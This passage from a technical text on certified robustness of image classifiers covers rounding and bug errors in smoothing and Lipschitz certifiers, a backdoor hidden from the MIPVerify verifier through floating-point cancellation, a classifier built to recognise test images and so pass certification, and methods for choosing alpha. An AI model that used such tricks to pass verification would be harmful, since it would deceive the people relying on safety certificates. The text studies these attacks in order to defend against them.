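A deterministic certificate involves no random sampling, but a bug or rounding error in the program that computes it can still make it false. The theorems behind both kinds of certificate are about real numbers, while computers usually work in floating point, which rounds the result of every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, and the 64-bit format keeps about 16. Smoothing is subject to these errors as well as the sampling error that α limits.

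### Rounded noise is not Gaussian

Voráček and Hein (2022) produced a false smoothing certificate with a few lines of code in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. The input is a single number, and the base classifier returns 1 if subtracting 210/255 and adding it back leaves the number exactly unchanged. This is always true with real numbers, but in floating point, every noisy copy of 210/255 (about 0.82) passed the test and only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 did. The smoothed classifier therefore gives these two inputs different classes. Yet at σ = 0.5, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, more than twice the distance to 0.

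Arithmetic with three significant digits shows why. Adding noise of −0.801 to 0.824 gives 0.023, which passes the test. A noisy copy of 0 can be 0.0234, because smaller numbers have room for more decimal places. Subtracting 0.824 from 0.0234 gives −0.8006, which rounds to −0.801. Adding 0.824 back gives 0.023 instead of 0.0234, so this number fails the test, which shows that the noise was not added to 0.824.

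The smoothing theorem assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so that the votes on one image's copies give information about the votes on the other's. Rounding can destroy this overlap in high dimensions. For a typical colour value at σ = 1, Voráček and Hein found a change of at most 2/255 that leaves no more than 99% of the noisy values obtainable from both the original and the changed value. If half the values of a CIFAR-10 image change in this way, the chance that a whole noisy copy could have come from both images is at most 0.99 to the power 1,536, or about two in ten million.

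They used this to build a classifier that recognizes noisy copies of particular test images. After they merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two, standard smoothing certified all of the 1,000 images they used at an L2 radius of 3, yet every one had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could attach such a component to an ordinary classifier and pass a certification test whose images it knew in advance.

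Their remedy rounds each noisy colour value to a whole brightness step before the base classifier receives it. Each rounded value then has only a few thousand possibilities. The program calculates their probabilities in advance to very high precision and draws from them using random 64-bit integers, instead of adding floating-point noise. The theorem still applies because the rounding step counts as part of the base classifier, which can be any function. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph, the chance that even one value differs from a perfect draw is below four in a million.

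When it reused the same noise for every image, the sound version took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.82 for the standard one. Reuse keeps each certificate valid, but errors on different images are no longer independent. With fresh noise for each image, the sound version took 31.7 seconds. On 500 images, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points at any noise level or radius. Rounding therefore seems to have little effect on ordinary smoothed networks, although Voráček and Hein tested only a few.

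### Rounding inside a verifier

MIPVerify is a complete verifier that turns the question into an optimization problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. The solver works in floating point, and Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used its rounding errors to find adversarial examples for images that MIPVerify had certified. Their attack has three steps:

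1. Dim a certified image until MIPVerify can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a mistake.
3. Alter the resulting image by random amounts of about 0.0000002 per colour value until rounding tips the prediction over.

The attack was run on 64 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using five ways of computing the same network's convolutions. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, and 32 of those successes were against a fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors. The attack had to search separately for each way of computing the network because the rounding errors differed.

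Loose bounds give some accidental protection against false certificates. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify such close cases. However, Jia and Rinard could make CROWN issue a false certificate by designing the network themselves. They gave the network a margin of only 0.0000001, which is smaller than the rounding error, and showed that later layers could scale the scores up to a normal size.

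An attacker doesn't need to alter the network or the original image beforehand. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, moved each image toward the decision boundary as far as the certified radius allowed, then tried neighbouring floating-point numbers. Against an MNIST network certified by β-CROWN, the attack succeeded for up to 15% of images when they also measured the size of the change in ordinary floating point. It succeeded less often, but still sometimes, when they used a guaranteed upper bound on that size.

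Reporting a slightly smaller radius does not restore the guarantee, because the rounding error depends on the data and the network. Jin and colleagues could still attack some radii after subtracting 0.1. They recommend directed rounding, in which every lower bound is rounded down and every upper bound is rounded up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one.

### Hidden behaviour and deployed networks

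Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used floating-point rounding to hide a backdoor from the verifier MIPVerify. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 equals 1, but 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ equals 0, because 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁷. They built a neuron that computes this sum whenever the top left pixel of an MNIST image is brighter than 0.05. The network added the numbers in the first order, so the neuron switched on and moved every prediction to the next digit. The solver used an order that gave 0, so it treated the neuron as always off.

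MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of test images were misclassified or could be attacked within an L-infinity radius of 0.1, the same figure as for the network without the backdoor. The correct figure was 100%. Such large weights are easy to spot, but the researchers could also disguise them by spreading the multiplication over 20 or 50 layers.

Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight by a random amount of up to one part in a billion. This stops the two huge weights from cancelling without affecting normal accuracy. In about half of the altered networks, the backdoor stops working. In one where it still worked, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the test images. The defence targets this particular trick, and they expect that other such tricks exist.

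Even a verifier that made no rounding errors could certify a network that misbehaves when it runs. Suppose a network behaves well as long as the sum above equals 1, its exact value. The verifier would correctly certify the network as a mathematical function, but on hardware that adds the numbers in the other order, the sum would be 0 and the network would misbehave. Someone could therefore design a network that passes verification and works properly on one machine but not on another.

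A proof covers the deployed program only if it allows for every order of operations the hardware might use. Zombori and colleagues note that the number of possible orders can be exponential when a processor adds many numbers in parallel. Jia and Rinard suggest specifying which implementations a verifier's proofs cover. Another option is a quantized network, which restricts weights and neuron values to coarse steps. If the steps are larger than any possible rounding error, every implementation can round to the same result.

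VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, catches only some false proofs. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organizers generally don't know the right answers. When tools disagree, the organizers rerun the proposed counterexample in one standard program and accept it if it works. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof still earns full points. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2025, say its bounds account for floating-point error.

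### Norm estimates that are too low

A Lipschitz certificate divides the margin by the network's Lipschitz constant, so underestimating the constant makes the certified radius too large. Many programs estimate the norm of a weight matrix $M$ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector $v$ by $M^\top M$ to turn it towards the direction that $M$ stretches most, then computes $\|Mv\|/\|v\|$. This ratio never exceeds the true norm, so stopping early can only make the estimate too low.

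Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces M with $M^\top M$, which squares every singular value. After n steps it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, then the $2^n$-th root of the result. This estimate is never below the true norm, and repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum. The table compares the two methods on a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, with power iteration starting from an unlucky vector, (0.001, 1).

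| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.006 | 2.000 |
| 5 | 1.592 | 2.000 |
| 10 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

After three steps, power iteration would give a certified radius almost twice as large as it should be. Its estimate barely changes over those steps, so a program that stops when the estimate settles would stop too soon.

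### Bugs in a published certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three further flaws in the published code for GloRo, the method that adds a "not certified" class.

GloRo's code estimated the norm of each layer by power iteration, which rescales a vector to length 1 at every step. To avoid dividing by zero, the code divided by the length plus 0.000000001. When a layer's weights are tiny, that constant is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks and the estimated norm comes out too low. Tobler and colleagues exploited this by taking an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halving the weights of the second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last, which leaves the network's Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. GloRo's code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius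 of 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most 13.2% of the 10,000 test images could have been robust at that radius.

Tied scores could make the code issue a false certificate. The code removed the top class from the list of rivals by matching its score, so it also removed any other class with the same score. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained and the code certified the prediction at every radius, although the correct radius is zero. An attacker who has the network's weights can search for inputs that produce such a tie, and the researchers found such inputs for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks.

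**Vanishing numbers.** For weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant rounded to zero, so the code again certified every input at every radius.

### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs that code meets its specification. The program uses Gram iteration and exact fractions instead of floating point. It computes the Lipschitz bounds once and then takes about 8 milliseconds per prediction.

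| Test set | L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Change from GloRo's code | Time to compute bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | −0.01 points | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | −0.03 points | about 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | −0.22 points | 19 hours |

Verification reduced accuracy only slightly on these networks. The larger loss comes from the limited choice of network, because the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. BRONet, which has no formally verified certifier, reaches 78.3% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius.

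The Dafny proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts. It also models the network itself in real arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding errors when the network runs.

As Brau and colleagues point out, LipNeXt trains with reduced precision, which makes its Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Small errors in the layers' norms multiply. If each of 32 layers had a norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the product would be 1.033 and every certified radius would be about 3% too large. Anyone certifying such a network should convert the final weights to 64-bit numbers and bound each layer's norm from above, rather than assume it is 1.

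### Comparing these errors with alpha

With α = 0.001, sampling produces at most one false certificate per thousand inputs on average, for any base classifier. No comparable rate is known for rounding errors or bugs. The 82 successes in 320 cases and the 15% success rate come from attackers who searched at the limit of what the verifier could prove, so they aren't estimates of how often ordinary certificates are false.

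The Dafny results give a rough limit on how many false certificates power iteration could cause. GloRo's code certified 1, 3 and 22 more correct predictions per 10,000 test images than the verified program did on the three test sets. Low norm estimates could have falsified at most these extra certificates, and some of them may be valid, because Gram iteration slightly overestimates the norm. An α of 0.001 would allow 10 errors per 10,000 on average, so the two risks are of similar size here.

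Rounding errors in running a Lipschitz network should matter less. Voráček and Hein estimate the error at about 10⁻⁸ per value in each layer for 32-bit numbers, and 1-Lipschitz layers don't magnify it. With 32 layers of 100,000 values each, the worst case would reduce the certified radius by about 0.0002. That would affect about 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, judging by how LipNeXt's certified accuracy falls between radii 0.14 and 0.28.

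In a common 16-bit format, the error is about 10⁻⁴ per value. The same calculation then reduces the radius by about 2, which is more than any radius these networks certify. In practice, rounding errors mostly cancel, so the true loss would be far smaller, but this is not guaranteed. The run that produces the certificate should therefore use at least 32-bit numbers.

A bug has no such limit, as the GloRo example shows, and lowering α does nothing to reduce the risk.

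### Checking a finished certificate

The simplest check is to attack the certified images with changes no larger than their certified radii. A single success refutes a deterministic certificate. With smoothing, a success might be due to an unlucky sample, so the next step is to certify the image again with fresh votes. Two independent sampling errors have a probability of at most one in a million, whereas a programming error will usually recur.

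Attacks are good at exposing gross errors like GloRo's but can miss those caused by rounding. Jin and colleagues needed a special search because standard attacks couldn't find changes whose size was below the radius only in the 13th decimal place. Other checks are more specific:

| Possible fault | Sign of trouble | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded noise | Votes collapse when many pixels change by 1/255 | Draw whole brightness steps using random integers |
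| Rounding in a verifier | A second verifier or higher precision gives a different answer | Use directed rounding |
| Hidden backdoor | Tiny random changes to the weights alter the result | Verify and deploy the altered network |
| Different deployed arithmetic | Scores differ between machines | Fix the implementation and verify that one, or quantize |
| Norm estimated from below | More steps or a new starting vector raise the estimate | Use Gram iteration |
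| Bug in a Lipschitz certifier | Halving one ReLU layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights changes the radii | Use a formally verified certifier |
| Low-precision training | A layer's norm exceeds 1 when recomputed in 64-bit | Divide the radii by the product of the recomputed upper bounds |

The most important checks depend on where the network came from. If the user trained it, the greatest risk is probably an ordinary bug, which attacks can often reveal. If an untrusted supplier provided it, successful verification isn't enough, because the supplier may have designed the network to exploit the certifier, as with the hidden MNIST backdoor and the classifier that recognizes its test images.

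## When a high-probability guarantee is enough

Sampling is the only source of error in a smoothing certificate whose failure probability, α, the user can set in advance. Making these failures a million times rarer takes about three times as many samples, so α is seldom a good reason to reject smoothing. However, people also use "high probability" to describe much weaker guarantees, some of which offer little protection against an attacker.

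### Three guarantees that involve probability

In randomized smoothing, α bounds the probability of issuing a false certificate. This bound applies to each input separately, even if an attacker picked the most difficult image available, as long as the attacker picked it before the certifier drew the noise.

A marginal guarantee limits the share of future inputs on which a certificate is false. The certificate may fail every time on one kind of image, such as photographs taken at night, as long as such images are rare. The guarantee also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the ones used to set up the method.

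Statistical verification estimates how often a random change to an input breaks a property. A very low rate is little assurance against an attacker who chooses the change. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies 0.1 from a flat decision boundary. Fewer than one in 10²⁷ random changes of L2 length 0.5 would cross the boundary, so random testing would almost certainly not find one. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary needs a change of just over 0.1. Cohen and colleagues considered a 2019 technique for efficiently estimating robustness to noise, but didn't use it because it seemed to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

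### What a smaller alpha costs

Besides objecting to an error rate of 0.1% in security-critical uses, *LipNeXt* argues that lowering the rate takes many more noisy copies.

For a given σ, the maximum certifiable radius depends only on the ratio of ln(1/α) to the number of votes. Lowering α while keeping the same maximum therefore requires the number of votes to grow in proportion to ln(1/α).

| α per certificate | Largest radius with 100,000 votes | Votes needed to reach 3.81σ | Certificates that can share a 0.1% risk |
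|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.81σ | 100,000 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.64σ | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.53σ | 300,000 | 1 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 3.45σ | 400,000 | 1 billion |

Lowering α shrinks the certified radius of many images by less than it shrinks the maximum radius. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of 100,000 votes for the top class, lowering α from 0.001 to one in a billion reduces the certified radius from 1.145 to 1.128. This fits the finding by Cohen and colleagues that certified accuracy on ImageNet is not very sensitive to α. A user who can accept slightly smaller radii doesn't need to triple the number of votes, which would take over three minutes when 100,000 votes take over one.

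### How wrong a false certificate is

α limits the chance that the certifier overstates the radius at all, and large overstatements are far rarer. Suppose the top class's true probability is 0.99 and σ is 0.5, so the smoothing formula gives a radius of 1.163. A sample so lucky that it occurs once in a million runs would give 1.173, which is less than 1% too large. Subtracting 1% from the reported radius would make a false certificate rarer than one in a million here.

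Large errors are practically impossible. An image exactly on the decision boundary would get a certified radius of 0.5 only if about 84,500 of 100,000 votes went to a class whose true probability is one half. The chance of that is below one in 10^10,000. These calculations apply only if the certifier draws and counts its votes correctly.

### Is 0.1% too much?

Sampling error is usually much smaller than other errors. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) applied smoothing to a 50-layer network and tested it on 2,048 ImageNet images. At an L2 radius of 0.14, smoothing certified 70.1% of the images, of which 56.1 percentage points were correctly classified and 14.0 were certified for the wrong class. The wrong-class certificates are valid, but the predictions are still wrong, and they are 140 times as frequent as the sampling errors allowed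 at α = 0.001. Deterministic methods can also certify wrong predictions.

Switching to a deterministic method may sacrifice more accuracy than the added certainty justifies. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is at least 7.8 percentage points below that of Cohen and colleagues' 2019 classifier. The switch removes the risk, at most 0.1% per input, that sampling error produces a false certificate, but bugs and rounding errors could still produce one.

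The objection is stronger where a rule requires absolute proof, or where someone must check the certificate without rerunning thousands of votes. A dishonest supplier could repeat the procedure with different noise and publish only the best result, but in the example above, even the best of a million runs would typically overstate the radius by only about 1%.

### When errors add up

The ten false certificates that α = 0.001 allows per 10,000 inputs, on average, hardly affect a published percentage. Cohen and colleagues proved that if a share s of m test images is certified and correct, then with probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise, the true certified accuracy is at least

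$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(s - \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}} - \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right).$$

With α and ρ both at 0.001, the correction lowers the reported 49% on 500 ImageNet images to 48.0% and the reported 61% on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to 60.8%. On ImageNet, the uncertainty from testing only 500 images is about four times as large as this correction.

The probability of at least one error across all certificates matters more when a single false certificate would be serious. If errors are independent and each occurs with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one among 10,000 certificates is over 99.99%. The union bound limits this chance to the sum of the individual error probabilities. The user can therefore keep it at or below 0.1% by setting each certificate's error probability to 0.001 divided by the number of certificates, as in the last column of the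 table above. The bound doesn't require independence, so it still holds if the certifier reuses the same noise for every image.

The risk of a false certificate adds up over repeated queries in the same way. Someone who submits one image 700 times at α = 0.001 has up to a 50% chance of at least one false certificate. A service could store its first answer for each image, but an attacker can alter one pixel slightly and try again, so it is safer to count every query. If the number of queries isn't known in advance, the service can divide a total failure probability α by allotting α/(k(k+1)) to the k-th query, as Voráček does for repeated tests on one image. With a total of 0.001, the millionth query gets about 10⁻¹⁵ and needs five times as many votes to reach the same maximum radius as a query at 0.001.

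Retrying gains the attacker little, because the resulting certificates overstate the radius only slightly. A service can allow for the overstatement by requiring a certified radius a little above the attacker's limit. It also has to draw fresh noise for every query, since an attacker who can predict the noise could search for an image on which those draws are misleading.

### A cheaper certificate with a marginal guarantee

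Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a proxy certificate, ProxC, that replaces the votes used for certification with a single run of the network. ProxC adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold takes four steps:

1. Collect 200 to 500 inputs like those the system will receive. They need no labels but must not come from the training data.
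2. Run ordinary smoothing on each, and note which ones it can't certify at the target radius.
3. Add noise to each input once, run the network and record the score.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which ProxC approves few enough of the inputs that smoothing couldn't certify.

A harmful approval occurs only if an attack changes the prediction and the score still exceeds the threshold. If smoothing certifies the original image, no permitted attack can change the prediction, so only uncertified images count as potential errors.

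The attacker may also alter an image to raise its chance of approval. The noise limits how fast that chance can change, just as it does for votes. To keep the error rate below 5% after any attack of size r, ProxC must keep it below

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - r/\sigma\right)$$

on the unaltered inputs in step 4. At σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 1.6% for 0.25, 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. The rule for choosing the threshold adds one imaginary error to the count, so reaching 0.08% would take about 1,200 inputs. With at most 500, ProxC can't certify anything at radius 0.75.

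The table compares ImageNet results at radius 0.14. The first three rows use the 50-layer network, and the number of runs includes those needed to choose the class.

| Method | Errors allowed | Certified | Certified and correct | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 0.1% for each input | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 5% of inputs on average | 56.1% | 48.5% | 51 |
| ProxC, then smoothing if it rejects | 5% of inputs on average | 72.4% | – | 829 |
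| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | None | – | 41.2% | 1 |

ProxC reduces the computation for certification by a factor of 1,950, but the system still takes a majority vote over 50 noisy copies of the input to choose the class, so total computation falls by a factor of 39. A simpler version, ProxC-A, uses one noisy run both to choose the class and to certify it, so its guarantee covers that single noisy prediction instead of the majority vote.

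ProxC's certified accuracy is 7.3 points above LipNeXt's. Even if all the permitted errors fell on correctly classified images, 43.5% would remain, slightly more than LipNeXt's 41.2%. But the two methods give different guarantees, and ProxC's advantage disappears if the user can't accept any errors.

Using smoothing as a fallback for ProxC appears to certify 2.3 percentage points more images than smoothing alone. The extra images are those that ProxC approved and smoothing could not certify, which are the same images counted in ProxC's measured error rate. Some of those predictions may be robust anyway, so 2.3% is an upper limit on harmful approvals in this test.

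The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, not of approvals. At radius 0.14, ProxC approves 56.1% of images, so up to 8.9% of its approvals could be false. This share can be much higher when approvals are rare. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics, with an attacker who inserts tokens (words or parts of words). For five insertions, ProxC approved 4.5% of the articles, and the measured error rate was 3.3%. So nearly three-quarters of its approvals had no smoothing certificate, even though the error rate was within the 5% limit.

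The limit also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration inputs, so the error rate with a particular set can exceed it. With a vision transformer at radius 0, the measured error rate was 5.8%. Errors may be concentrated in rare classes. An attacker who can choose which image to send, and not just alter images from the usual source, could look for those classes and exploit them repeatedly.

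A version with more extensive calibration, ProxC-H, estimates each calibration input's approval rate from up to 20,000 noisy copies. It divides a total error probability of 0.001 among the inputs and uses the union bound to cover all the estimates at once. On the vision transformer, this raised the share of images certified at radius 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8%, compared with 68.4% for smoothing. It also certified 38.9% at radius 0.75, which the ordinary version couldn't reach. The extra computation happens only once, before deployment.

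Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest ProxC for auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness, and deciding which queries need a full certificate. These uses can tolerate a known average error rate.

### Probabilistic answers in VNN-COMP 2025

The 2025 verification competition ranked two tools whose answers were partly or wholly statistical. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, normally computes a guaranteed range for the network's outputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that it also has a method based on conformal prediction, which sets a limit from sample data much as ProxC does. This method handles large networks and inputs better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox tests points spread across the input region, then searches near the most extreme results for worse ones. It can then report that a property holds, a verdict its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound".

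The rules had no separate category for such verdicts, so they received the same scores as proofs, with ten points for a correct verdict and a 150-point penalty for a wrong one. A tool that guesses therefore gains points on average if it is wrong less than one time in 16, for example with a 5% error rate.

The organizers published a second ranking for a reason unrelated to probabilistic guarantees. Rounding made some counterexamples work on one machine and not another, so this ranking accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating a property by up to one millionth. NNV dropped from fifth place to sixth, and 19 of its verdicts that a property held became errors. The results tables don't show whether the conformal method produced those verdicts.

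SobolBox finished last in both rankings. Of the 1,122 properties it correctly "proved" under the first set of rules, 382 counted as errors under the second, because sampling had missed inputs at which the network came within a millionth of violating the property.

Two benchmarks had answers known in advance, which makes unsound verdicts easier to catch. SoundnessBench contains only false properties, some with counterexamples designed to be hard for attacks to find, and SAT ReLU contains 50 true properties and 50 false ones. In the longer term, the organizers want to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. Sampling alone couldn't provide such a proof.

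### What safety standards ask for

Aviation has some of the strictest numerical targets. Under European and American guidance, catastrophic failures in large passenger aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose an aircraft certifies one image per second by smoothing. To keep false certificates below that rate, each certificate would need an α of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³, which takes 418,000 votes for a maximum radius of 3.81σ. At half a millisecond per vote, about the fastest rate in the timings given earlier, the aircraft would need over 200 data-centre GPUs, so the practical obstacle is computation rather than the probabilistic guarantee.

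This calculation is only a rough guide to what a regulator would require. A false certificate does harm only if an attack or disturbance also occurs, and ordinary misclassifications would exceed the target long before sampling errors did. Aviation practice also addresses mistakes in software design by requiring more rigorous development and checking for more critical functions, not by assigning failure probabilities to those mistakes.

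For neural networks, much of this work involves formal methods. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to select and apply them to prove robustness properties. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, published a study of formal methods with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace that year. In a benchmark description reprinted by Kaulen and colleagues, Collins states that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification methods to be approved.

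The Collins benchmark also shows that aircraft makers want to prove more than that a predicted class is stable. Its networks estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from sensor readings. One property limits how much the estimate may change when 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction as a reading changes, or to stay within an expected range under given conditions. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers none of these, because it applies only to a smoothed classifier's predicted class.

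Anyone seeking approval should ask the authority early whether it accepts certificates based on sampling. Lowering α doesn't turn a sampled certificate into a formal proof, even if the remaining risk is negligible.

### Deciding which guarantee is enough

1. **Write down the property.** If it concerns the original network, or anything other than a class staying the same within a ball, smoothing doesn't cover it. Use a verifier.
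2. **Check the rules.** If a regulator or contract requires a proof without random sampling, use a deterministic method.
3. **Describe the attacker.** If the attacker can choose which inputs to send, rule out marginal guarantees and statistical verification. If the attacker can only alter inputs from the usual source, a marginal guarantee may be enough for monitoring or screening. Statistical verification is suitable when the only threat is random disturbance.
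4. **Set α.** Count the certificates the system will issue over its lifetime, including repeated queries, and choose an acceptable chance that any of them is false. Divide that chance by the count. A service that certifies a million images a day for a year and accepts a 1% chance needs an α of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹.
5. **Calculate the votes.** Multiply 100,000 by ln(1/α)/ln(1,000) to keep the usual maximum radius. The service in step 4 would need about 352,000 votes per image, or roughly 3,300 GPUs at the rate given earlier for classical smoothing. If that is affordable and fast enough, smoothing's guarantee will do.
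6. **If it is too expensive, certify less or change the method.** The service could certify only its most important queries. It could also screen them with ProxC if step 3 allows a marginal guarantee, or use a Lipschitz network if its accuracy is high enough.
7. **Measure the wrong predictions that receive certificates.** Use labelled test images. If their share is well above α, as it was in the ImageNet test, a more accurate classifier will prevent more harm than a smaller α.

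## Combining smoothing with Lipschitz bounds

Randomized smoothing is itself a Lipschitz method, because averaging over noise limits how fast the vote probabilities can change as the image changes. Limiting the base network's Lipschitz constant as well can increase the certified radii. For some threat models, a short list of noise patterns can replace random sampling. Other systems use a diffusion model as the base classifier, or use a smoothed model for only some images.

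| Combination | Guarantee | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing a network with a proved Lipschitz constant | High-probability | Weights, and a design that keeps the constant small |
| Smoothing with an estimated Lipschitz constant | None | Gradients |
| Averaging class scores instead of votes | High-probability, if the scoring rule is fixed in advance | Class scores |
| Running every noise pattern on a finite list | Deterministic | Predicted classes, from a network trained on that noise |
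| Smoothing a diffusion classifier | High-probability | A diffusion model that accepts a class as input |
| Routing between a smoothed and an ordinary model | High-probability on one route, none on the other | Class scores from the smoothed model's base network |

### Why smoothing gives a Lipschitz bound

Salman and colleagues gave a second proof of the certified radius, based on how fast a class's probability can change with the input. Let F be 1 where the base classifier returns class A and 0 elsewhere, and let z be standard normal noise. The probability of A is then $p(x) = E[F(x + \sigma z)]$, the average of F over the noise.

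1. Move the image in a direction u of length 1. Differentiating the normal density shows that p changes at the rate $E[F(x + \sigma z)\,(z \cdot u)]/\sigma$. Each noisy copy that gets the label A therefore counts in proportion to how far it lies in direction u.
2. For a given p, this rate is highest when F is 1 on exactly the copies that lie furthest in that direction. Any other arrangement could swap a nearer copy for a further one, which would raise the rate and leave p unchanged. The highest rate is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$, where φ is the standard normal density.
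3. Now track $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ instead of p. It changes $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$ times as fast, so the density cancels and the rate is at most 1/σ everywhere.

A change δ can therefore lower $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most the same amount. The two can't meet until

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

which is the radius in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. The proof also works if F is any score between 0 and 1 instead of a vote.

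The plain Lipschitz bound on p also follows from Step 2. The density φ is never above $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so p changes by at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ per unit of distance. At p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, this bound gives a radius of 0.61, compared with 1.16 from the inverse normal scale.

Salman and colleagues' version of the plain bound is twice as loose and would give 0.31. Their remark that the two bounds agree when the top class has only a small lead is true only with the sharper constant. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) derived that constant by assuming the base network is Lipschitz, but step 2 shows that it holds for any base classifier.

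### A base network with a known constant

Smoothing's worst case is a base classifier that switches abruptly from one class to another. A network whose scores have Lipschitz constant L can't do this. A score needs a distance of at least 1/L to rise from 0 to 1, so the worst case is a ramp instead of a cliff. Delattre and colleagues proved that the smoothed score then changes at a rate of at most

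$$L \cdot P\left(|\sigma z| < \frac{1}{2L}\right),$$

where z is a single standard normal number. The second factor is the chance that a noisy copy of a point halfway up the ramp is still on the ramp. The result is lower than L, the limit without smoothing, and lower than $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, the limit from smoothing alone.

Combining the two bounds helps most at $\sigma = 1/(L\sqrt{2\pi})$, where the bound from smoothing alone equals $L$. The combined bound is then 21% lower than either, so certified radii are just over a quarter larger. The gain shrinks quickly at other noise levels. With twice as much noise, the combined bound is only 6% below the bound from smoothing alone, and with half as much it is 1% below $L$.

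Delattre and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small network whose design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 5. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image and a failure probability of 0.001. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at each L2 radius.

| Method | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound alone | 40.0 | 33.6 | 27.2 | 24.6 | 13.7 | 9.2 |
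| Smoothing alone, plain bound | 47.9 | 32.0 | 28.2 | 27.9 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Combined bound | 52.6 | 46.2 | 39.1 | 35.1 | 21.9 | 13.5 |

The combination beats the better of its two components by 4 to 13 percentage points, but the new bound can't account for all of this gain. If the bound were the only difference, the combination would certify the same images at radius 0.25 that smoothing certifies at 0.197, which would be at most 32.0% of images. The reported figure is 39.1%, so something else must have differed between the runs.

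The comparison also uses the plain bound for smoothing instead of the stronger inverse normal one. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier certified 61% at radius 0.25, though with a larger network. The experiment therefore shows that the two bounds can reinforce each other, but not that combining them beats smoothing as normally used. The combination also took 0.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.004 for the Lipschitz bound alone.

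Errors in the Lipschitz constant can invalidate a hybrid's certificates. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) add noise inside a network as well as to its input. They argue that each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, and that any stack of these blocks does too. The second claim doesn't follow, since two layers that each double their input together quadruple it. For ten blocks, multiplying the blocks' bounds gives an upper bound of 1,024, so radii based on 2 could be 512 times too large.

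Their results table reports 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images certified at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.25. At that noise level, the ordinary smoothing theorem can't certify a radius above 0.95 even with 100,000 unanimous votes, so it can't support this figure.

### Averaging scores instead of votes

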